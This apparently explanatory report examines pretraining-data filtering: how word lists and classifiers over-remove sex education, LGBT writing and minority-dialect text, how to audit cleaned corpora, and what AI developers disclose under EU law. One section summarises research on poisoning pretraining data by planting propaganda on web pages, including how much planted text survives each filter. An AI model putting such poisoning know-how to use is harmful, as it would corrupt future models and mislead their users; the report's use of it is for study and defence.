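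Models can also be more consistent than people. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* found that language models agreed with one another more than human labellers did, and that a majority vote among different models beat any single model. But consistency doesn't show that the labels are right. If three models each mislabel 10% of documents, the majority is wrong on only 2.8% when their mistakes are independent, but on 10% when they all mislabel the same documents. Models trained on similar web text may well make the same mistakes, such as missing an unfamiliar slur.

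Mendu and colleagues found that a prompt can work with one model and fail with another. A developer therefore can't rely on someone else's test, and people still have to label a test set for each policy and language.

Language models could help most with the search for missed documents. Idahl and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model could label the 1.9 million retained documents in the sampling example in about 20 hours on one graphics processor, and people would read only those it flagged. The count would leave out any harmful documents the model failed to flag. The developer can estimate how many it misses by testing it on harmful documents that people found by other means.

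## What over-filtering removes

Over-filtering most affects legitimate text that shares vocabulary with unwanted material, such as sex education. Researchers have also documented losses of writing about gay, lesbian and transgender people, and of writing in minority dialects.

### Why accuracy hides the loss of sex education

A page on contraception has to contain words for body parts and sexual acts, as pornography does, so filtering with a word list removes both. A classifier that processes the whole page can also use other evidence, such as a paragraph on side effects or a clinic's opening hours.

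Suppose a crawl contains 100,000 sex-education pages and 5 million pornographic ones, and a developer is choosing between a word list and a classifier. The removal rates are invented.

| | Word list | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Education pages removed | 60,000 (60%) | 10,000 (10%) |
| Pornographic pages removed | 4.75 million (95%) | 4.5 million (90%) |
| Total mistakes | 310,000 | 510,000 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 90% |
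| Precision | 98.8% | 99.8% |

The word list is more accurate overall, yet it removes six times as many education pages as the other filter. Accuracy barely reflects this because pornographic pages outnumber education pages 50 to 1. Even if the word list removed every education page, its accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point. Precision doesn't distinguish the filters either, since both score about 99%.

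The developer therefore has to count errors separately for each group of pages. Switching from the word list to the classifier keeps 50,000 more education pages but also 250,000 more pornographic ones. The switch is worthwhile if losing an education page does more than five times as much harm as keeping a pornographic one.

Richardson, Resnick and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in their 2002 paper, *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* They imitated teenagers' web searches and tested seven blocking products on the results.

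| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least strict | 1.4% | 87% |
| Moderate | 5% | 90% |
| Strictest | 24% | 91% |

The strictest setting blocked 17 times as many health sites as the mildest, but only four percentage points more of the pornography. Health sites related to sexuality were blocked more often than average. Even at the mildest setting, the products blocked about 10% of the health sites that came up for some searches, such as "condoms" and "gay". At the strictest, they blocked about half of all sexual-health sites, according to The Advocate (2002). The blocked sites included a US government page on sexually transmitted diseases.

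These products are old and were built to filter browsing, not to clean training data. But some developers still filter training corpora with blocklists made for schools, so they may over-filter in similar ways.

### What C4's word list removed

The best-known case in language model training is C4, whose developers removed any page containing even one word from a list of obscenities. The list was originally made to keep those words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the collection with and without this filter to see what it removed.

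The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. The share of tokens was higher because deleted pages were, on average, more than three times as long as those kept. A longer page has more chances to contain a listed word, so a rule that deletes a page for a single listed word removes a larger share of long articles than short ones.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, religion, law, politics or infant care, but some consisted of hate speech.

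The researchers also measured how strongly each of 22 identity terms was associated with deletion. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", were more strongly associated with it than terms for race or ethnicity. In samples of 50 deleted pages per term, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage. Because the samples were small, either figure could be off by more than ten percentage points. The 22 terms included "transgender", but the paper's summary highlights only the terms for sexual orientation.

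Dialect made an even larger difference. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in what the paper calls Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of pages in White-aligned English. In the finished C4, 97.8% of pages were in White-aligned English and 0.07% were in African American English.

The list also affected tokenization. Google built the vocabulary of T5, a model trained on C4, from the cleaned text, so T5 has no single token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex".

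### How reliable the dialect figures are

Dodge and colleagues identified dialects with a statistical model based on tweets and census data, and it makes many mistakes on web pages. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English read C4 texts that the same model had assigned to the dialect. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the model gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave more than 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names, so some of the 42% may have been search-engine spam.

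Deas and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer filters. They ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages in African American English and in White mainstream English, and 13 were more likely to remove the African American English pages. They chose the pages with the same unreliable dialect model, though with a stricter cut-off, so the result has some of the same weakness.

A separate test avoided that problem for one kind of text by using transcripts of recorded conversations between speakers of the dialect. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep these transcripts than song lyrics or tweets. Such speech is rare on the web, however, so the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

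### What happens to a model's language

A corpus can lose text without the model becoming noticeably worse. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested a model directly by applying four methods of reducing toxic output to GPT-2, which OpenAI had already trained. The method closest to filtering was further training on only nontoxic comments. The other three used a toxicity classifier or a second language model to influence the output.

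The researchers then measured perplexity, or prediction error, on harmless tweets. The methods that changed the model's predictions made it worse at predicting ordinary tweets, and worse still at predicting tweets in African American English or tweets that mentioned minorities. With one of the classifier-based methods, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". People who compared the models' continuations of tweets found that the detoxified models strayed from the topic more often if the tweet was in African American English.

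Xu and colleagues blame the labels in the toxicity data. The people who label comments often don't know the dialect and mistake it for abuse. Many truly abusive comments target minorities and therefore mention them. A classifier trained on such data learns to treat the dialect and the identity terms as signs of toxicity.

A pretraining filter built from the same labels would probably make the same mistakes. But the experiment used GPT-2, a small model that had already learned from unfiltered text, so it doesn't show how much damage filtering before pretraining would do.

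### Quality and language filters

Filters unrelated to harm can also remove some people's writing more than others'. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page. It applied ten filters that select for quality or for English, and compared whose pages each removed.

One classifier scored pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages eliminated about 20% of the pages by people who called themselves "momma", "wedding planner" or "dental assistant". A set of simple rules about length, repetition and common words removed 47% of pages from women's fashion websites and 19% of pages from legal websites. Many of the fashion pages were product listings, which are probably unnecessary for training a language model.

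Filters for English removed many pages from Asia, even among websites on similar topics. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, while others were in English but contained so many foreign names that the software misclassified them.

Some results do not fit a simple pattern of favouring the powerful. Nearly all the filters favoured individuals' pages over organisations' pages, and a country's scores were not significantly related to its economic output.

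### Removal rates by gender and origin

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared filters for harm and quality on the same text. They surveyed technical reports and found eight types of strategy for keeping harmful text out of a corpus, but few recent reports gave enough detail to repeat the filtering. They therefore rebuilt seven filters from earlier work and applied them to five samples of about 103,000 English web pages each.

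On average, each sample contained 128,000 mentions of people whose gender and origin the researchers could look up in Wikidata, a public database. "Post-colonial" refers to people from formerly colonised countries and to minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
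|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| fastText classifier from Dolma | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check, a classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Resemblance to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

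The five harm filters removed women at least as often as men of the same origin, and in some cases two to four times as often. The two quality filters removed men more often and removed far more text than the harm filters, so a developer who checks only the harm filter will miss most of the losses.

Women account for 21.5% of mentions in the unfiltered samples. The word list would lower that share slightly, to 21.2%. The Reddit-based filter would raise it to 24.7%, which would look like an improvement to someone who checked only the shares, but the filter would also delete a third of the mentions of women.

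Quality filters are also a poor substitute for harm filters. The Wikipedia-based quality filter kept more than 90% of the sentences that the harm filters flagged.

Some removals were probably intentional. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed. Other removals look like mistakes. "Dick", one of the five most frequent matches for C4's word list, is also a man's name. "Married to" was among the five most frequent matches for the slur list.

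The study covers only people well known enough to have a Wikipedia page. Filters may treat writing by or about everyone else differently.

### Transgender mentions and human judgement

Stranisci also led a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, which searched for words such as "transgender" as well as named people. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender (not transgender) people. The Dolma classifier flagged 20.5% and 23.0%, respectively, so filtering doesn't have to produce this gap.

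The researchers say they calculated these percentages only on sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, so the percentages don't apply to the whole web. If so, the four filters' rates should add up to at least 100% for every group. They do for transgender mentions, but they add up to only 77% for cisgender mentions. If the cisgender group included sentences that no filter had flagged, leaving those out would raise the word list's rate for that group to at least 63% and cut the gap by half or more.

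Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information. For example, the Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, and one student objected that removing it would mean a "loss of health related infos".

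The 88.5% could be much higher than the filters' actual error rate on the web, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and mistakes are probably more common among those. Two students are also too few to represent people's views on what is harmful, and although they gave the same answer for 85% of sentences, their kappa was only 0.46. The finding is still good evidence that these filters flag a lot of text that reasonable people would keep.

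### Sexual-health knowledge in finished models

Researchers do not seem to have published a direct measurement of how much sexual-health knowledge a model loses because of pretraining filters. Existing tests evaluate finished models. Examples are *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) and *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026), which covers questions in Nepali. A poor answer in such a test could result from filtering, a shortage of text in the language, or post-training. The test itself can also be at fault, and *Beyond the Rubric* (2025) criticises sexual-health benchmarks for cultural misalignment.

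Refusals make the results even harder to interpret, because a model that refuses to answer may still have learned the answer. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), language models answered a survey about abortion while playing 627 different people. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused at least once in three attempts for 17.1% of those people.

A developer could test whether filtering sexual content removes knowledge of sexual health by repeating the paired-model experiments on weapons knowledge with a sexual-content filter. Testing the models before post-training would avoid most refusals. The questions should cover contraception, infections and pregnancy, with some on unrelated medicine to show whether any loss is specific to sexual health.

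The closest evidence is Rathi and Radford's test with everyday health questions. But they were trying to remove medicine altogether, so the test is weak evidence about the effects of a filter that removes some sex education by accident.

### The case for accepting some losses

Counting lost pages probably exaggerates how much knowledge a model loses, because many facts appear on more than one page. In the example with invented figures, the word list still leaves 40,000 education pages, and basic facts about contraception would appear on thousands of them. Rare facts, such as an unusual complication of hormone treatment, are more likely to be lost. If a fact appears on only five pages and the filter removes each one independently with a probability of 60%, the chance of losing all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the fact appears on only one page, the chance is 60%.

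Some removals may also improve how a model represents a group. Dodge and colleagues read deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that most were offensive or sexual. A model trained on all of them might learn to associate those words with pornography. Deas and colleagues found that C4's word list reduced the share of inappropriate and stereotyping text among pages labelled African American English. This finding is weak because their three readers rarely agreed on what counted as inappropriate.

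Lucy and colleagues point out that a website's creator may prefer to have their writing left out of a training corpus. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more text from a community without its consent can threaten people's privacy.

Mild filters can have little effect on health information, too. KFF's *See No Evil* (2002), a summary of the blocking-software study, concludes that filters could block pornography without significantly impeding access to health information, provided nobody set them to their strictest level. This is a good reason to accept the losses from a mild filter, but not those from a strict one, which removed far more health information for very little extra benefit.

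### Exempt sources and better classifiers

A developer can protect many legitimate pages by exempting trusted websites from the sexual-content filter. Université Toulouse Capitole's *UT1 Blacklists* (2017), the school blocklist that several training corpora use, has a separate category for sex-education sites that "can be misdetected as porn", but that category has only 20 entries. A developer who uses the list's adult category, as *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* describes, has to apply the exemptions separately.

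Twenty websites are far too few for a multilingual corpus. A better list would include the websites of health ministries, hospitals, medical publishers and organisations for gay and transgender people in each language. They should still go through the checks for spam, personal data and illegal images.

Developers who use a commercial list should first check how it defines its categories. Microsoft has separate categories for sex education and pornography, but Kaspersky's *Information about website categories* puts sex education under "Adult content". Exemptions can also be incomplete. According to NDTV, the moderate settings in the 2002 study were meant to allow sex education and medical sites but blocked 5% of health sites.

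Many useful pages are on websites that nobody has listed, and to keep them the developer needs a classifier that considers context. Its training examples should include plenty of education pages with explicit vocabulary, labelled as acceptable. People who know a dialect or community should label the text in which it appears, or the classifier may learn the mistakes that Xu and colleagues describe.

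A developer who already has a word list can combine it with the classifier in a cascade, deleting only the pages that both flag. In the invented example, this would remove 6% of education pages and 85.5% of pornographic ones if the two made independent mistakes. In practice, the figure for education pages would probably be closer to the classifier's own 10%, because both are likely to flag a very explicit page on sexual technique.

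### Removing less and adding text back

Removing only the passage with the listed word works well when a long document uses the word once, incidentally. If a 2,000-word article has a listed word in a 20-word sentence, deleting the sentence removes 1% of the text instead of all of it. This approach would have kept much of the long writing that the one-word rule removed from C4.

Deleting only the explicit sentences works badly when the whole page is about sex. In a guide to condoms, the sentences with the most explicit vocabulary are likely to be the ones that explain how to use a condom. Deleting those would leave a page that recommends condoms without the instructions. Token-level filtering, which Rathi and Radford tested for medical text, has the same problem if its classifier can't distinguish instructions from pornography.

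The last option is to add good material after filtering. In the invented example, training on the 40,000 surviving education pages 2.5 times would restore the original amount of sex education text. As with OpenAI's reweighted images, though, it would not restore anything that appeared only in the deleted material. To replace that, the developer needs new text, for instance from health agencies and medical publishers that agree to provide it.

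For minority dialects, the choice of new text matters as much as the amount. Deas and colleagues found that about 12% of the C4 documents labelled African American English shared runs of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. The people who reviewed texts for the study thought about half of those with features of the dialect were unlikely to be by native speakers. Some were company posts imitating the dialect. Scraping more of the same kind of text could make a model's version of the dialect more of a caricature. Speakers of the dialect should therefore help choose the sources and decide which of their own writing or conversations to contribute.

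## Checking the cleaned corpus and disclosing what was done

A filter that did well on labelled examples can still fail on the full corpus because of a software bug, a bad threshold or a kind of text that nobody labelled. Developers therefore need to check the cleaned corpus as well as the filter. They first count documents, which takes the least effort, and then search the remaining text. Training test models takes the most effort. The companies with the best-known models publish almost none of the results of these checks.

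### Counting by source, language and topic

At each step, the developer records how many documents and tokens went in and how many came out, with separate counts for every source, language and topic. The topic counts require documents to be labeled by topic before filtering starts. Beam's pipeline sorts pages by subject early on, so it could produce some of these counts with little extra work.

The numbers in this example are invented:

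| | Raw | After quality filter | After harm filter | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 100 million | 50 million | 48 million | 48% |
| Swahili | 1 million | 200,000 | 190,000 | 19% |
| Sexual health, English | 100,000 | 60,000 | 24,000 | 24% |

The harm filter removed only 4% of the documents that reached it, but 60% of the sexual-health pages. The Swahili text shrank even more overall, almost entirely because of the quality filter. Without a count after each step, the developer would know that both groups had shrunk but not which filter to fix.

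A count that is too low can also reveal a mistake. If a word list removes nothing from the German pages, the software may have failed to load the German list. Counting programs by licence would probably have exposed the bug in ROOTS that left out most kinds of licensed code.

### Searching for text that should be gone

The next check is to search the cleaned corpus for known bad examples, such as documents that reviewers found in an earlier version. The developer should not use examples that helped build the filter, because the filter is likely to catch those. Hashes find exact copies, containment finds excerpts, and embeddings find reworded versions.

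If the search finds nothing, the filter may have worked, or the crawl may never have contained those documents. To tell the difference, the developer can add test documents to a copy of the raw data, follow them through each step, and then delete the copy so the test documents never reach training.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test to study text that outsiders plant on web pages to influence future models. They inserted such text into stored copies of crawled pages rather than live ones, then applied the filters from Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3.

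1. Simple quality rules kept 28.8% of the pages.
2. A filter for English kept 40.4% of those.
3. A quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder.
4. Together they kept 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or about 5.5%.

Removing duplicate documents made no difference. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attempt to plant text on a random page has a 0.13% chance of getting that text into the final corpus, after allowing for pages where planting is impossible and for text lost in extraction. That chance is low, but a fairly small number of documents can change a model's behaviour.

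The filters hardly distinguished planted text from ordinary text. Of the pages with ordinary text in the same places, 7.2% survived, so most of the planted text probably disappeared because the filters rejected the whole page. A multilingual corpus might keep more of it because it would not have a filter for English. Rewriting the documents with a language model doesn't solve the problem either, since about two thirds of the planted false claims survived.

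Quality and toxicity filters are not designed to detect plausible, well-written false claims. A developer could search for unusual claims that appear on many unrelated websites, or give more weight to sources that people have checked.

### Training small models to compare

The developer trains two small models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, to see how filtering affects what a model learns, because counts and searches of the corpus can't show this. The experiments on weapons knowledge made the same comparison. Training a second pair with different random starting weights shows how much scores vary by chance.

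The tests should cover the removed subject, its closest legitimate neighbours, and something unrelated as a control.

| Removed text | Legitimate subjects to test |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Virology, vaccines, treatment of infections |
| Pornography | Contraception, sexual health, romantic fiction |
| Hate speech | Recognising abuse, the history of racism, minority dialects |
| Self-harm instructions | Prevention advice, treatment of overdoses |

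An average over general subjects is a poor substitute for the score on the affected subject. MMLU covers 57 subjects, including virology. If a filter lowered the virology score by 20 points and left the others unchanged, the equally weighted average would fall by only about 0.35 points.

### How small models can mislead

**Effects can change with scale.** Graf and colleagues trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters on data that included small amounts of planted text favouring one company over a competitor. Before post-training, the planted text had roughly the same effect at every size. After post-training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. Testing only the smallest model would have overstated how much of the bias would reach users of a larger one.

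Other effects grow with model size. Rathi and Radford found that filtering made a bigger difference in larger models, and Kazdan and colleagues found that a shortage of distinct text did too. A developer should therefore test at least three model sizes and look at the trend, although even a clear trend may not continue in a model a thousand times larger.

**Multiple-choice scores are noisy.** If two models each answer about a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is roughly:

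1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

With 1,000 questions and scores near 30%, the margin of error is 4 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take 16,000 questions. Giving both models the same questions narrows the margin somewhat, but a 2-point difference on one such test is still weak evidence.

These tests can also make a filter appear harmless when the model is small. A model that scores 26% on four-option questions is already near the 25% expected by chance, so its score can barely fall. Prediction loss on unseen text about the subject is often more informative, because it can reveal partial knowledge that doesn't yet produce correct answers.

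**Replacement text has its own effects.** Suppose a filter removes 10 billion tokens from a corpus of 100 billion, and the developer wants to train the filtered and unfiltered models on 100 billion tokens each. The developer could replace the missing tokens by repeating the remaining text, adding general web pages or adding harmless biology text, and each choice would produce a different model. O'Brien's team found that extra biology text prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. A third model can help separate the effects of the filter from those of the replacement text. For this model, the developer removes 10 billion tokens at random from the original corpus and adds the same replacement text as in the filtered corpus. If the third model does as badly as the filtered one, the filter's choice of documents probably didn't cause the poor performance.

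### What companies disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long but describes data cleaning in one sentence. That sentence names deduplication and classification but gives no thresholds, removal rates or list of the material the classifiers target.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names more methods, but says only that screening for illegal content "may include" keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers. In an earlier outline, OpenAI (2025) is more specific about sources, and lists websites that collect personal data and sites known for spam among those it excludes. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI also mentions classifiers for explicit material, including sexual content involving minors. None of these accounts gives amounts.

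Google says it deduplicated and filtered the training data for the Gemini 3 Pro family. But it says only that the filtering "may" cover categories such as pornography, so readers can't tell what it removed.

Open projects publish much more:

| Model | Amount removed | Example of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | Not given |
| Gemini 3 Pro family | Not given | Not given |
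| Apertus | 5% of documents in each of nine languages, for toxicity | The highest-scoring 5% |
| Olmo 3 | 252.6 billion documents reduced to 9.7 billion | Probability of being English above 0.65 |

Open projects also publish their filtering software, so outsiders could repeat the test Graf and colleagues ran on Dolma 3's filters, but they can't run it on the filters for Claude, GPT or Gemini.

### What European law requires

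The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. It asks for:

- the size of the training data, in three broad ranges for each type of content;
- the names of large public datasets;
- the web domains that supplied the most scraped content, up to the top 10% of all domains, with a shorter list for small companies;
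- a general description of measures to remove illegal content.

The template doesn't require developers to report thresholds, error rates or the amount of data removed. It also excludes data selection meant to improve a model's abilities, so developers don't have to describe their quality filters. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for accepting broad ranges instead of precise figures on dataset size and composition.

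Regulators can request information that developers don't have to make public. Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires developers to document their cleaning and filtering methods for the authorities, though some open models are exempt. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to disclose whether they cleaned or modified their datasets and why.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code or in other ways, as the law firm Pinsent Masons (2025) explains. Signing the code doesn't replace the public summary, so OpenAI, which has signed it, still had to complete the template.

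The summary became mandatory for new models on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The deadline seems to have had some effect. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries. All three have since published summaries.

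Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. As well as asking about safety, officials asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including companies that had not published a summary, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores repeated requests risks a fine.

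### How good the summaries are

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin grade the summaries for transparency and usefulness, using a method developed in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Their online tracker, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need a summary but don't have one. Apertus received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra received C+ and D+, the Gemini 3 Pro family C+ and C, and Claude Fable 5.1 C and D+.

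These grades mostly measure whether people can find out which data a company used and exercise their rights over that data, so a company could earn a high grade without publishing any error rates for its filters.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes gaps in the summaries. As of August, no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. The summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 Pro list only kinds of website, such as legal and government resources. Most developers that used Common Crawl didn't identify the version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. xAI's summary for Grok mentioned no measures against child sexual abuse material in its section on illegal content.

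### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have reason to keep their filtering methods secret, because they compete partly on data and a good filter can take months of experiments to develop. The European Commission accepted this argument and designed its template to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". But a company can publish how much text it removed in each language without revealing its classifier. Reflection published token counts for several stages of Beam's pipeline and still competes with other developers.

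Disclosure can also lead to lawsuits. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. The AI Accountability Lab found that the summaries mention none of the data sources involved in current AI lawsuits. Companies have an interest in not naming such sources, but one of the law's stated purposes is to help people enforce their rights. The risk of a lawsuit is a much weaker reason to withhold a filter's error rates, because they don't identify anyone's work.

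The best argument for keeping a filter's details secret is that someone who has the exact word list and threshold can rewrite a text until it passes. This is a good reason to keep a blocklist of weapons terms private, but the developer can still publish the categories it covers, the amount of text removed and the results of tests. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from running the filter to find its weaknesses. It may offer little protection against planted text, since Dolma 3's filters treated that text much like any other.

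### Questions to ask about a developer's account

1. Does it describe what the developer did for this particular model, or only what its filtering "may include"?
2. Does it define each unwanted category and give examples of similar text that the developer kept?
3. Does it report the documents and tokens removed at each step, by language and topic?
4. Did people measure precision and recall on samples from the actual corpus?
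5. Did the developer test the legitimate subjects closest to the removed text?
6. Does it identify the replacement text and the sizes of the test models?
7. Has anyone outside the company been able to check the results?
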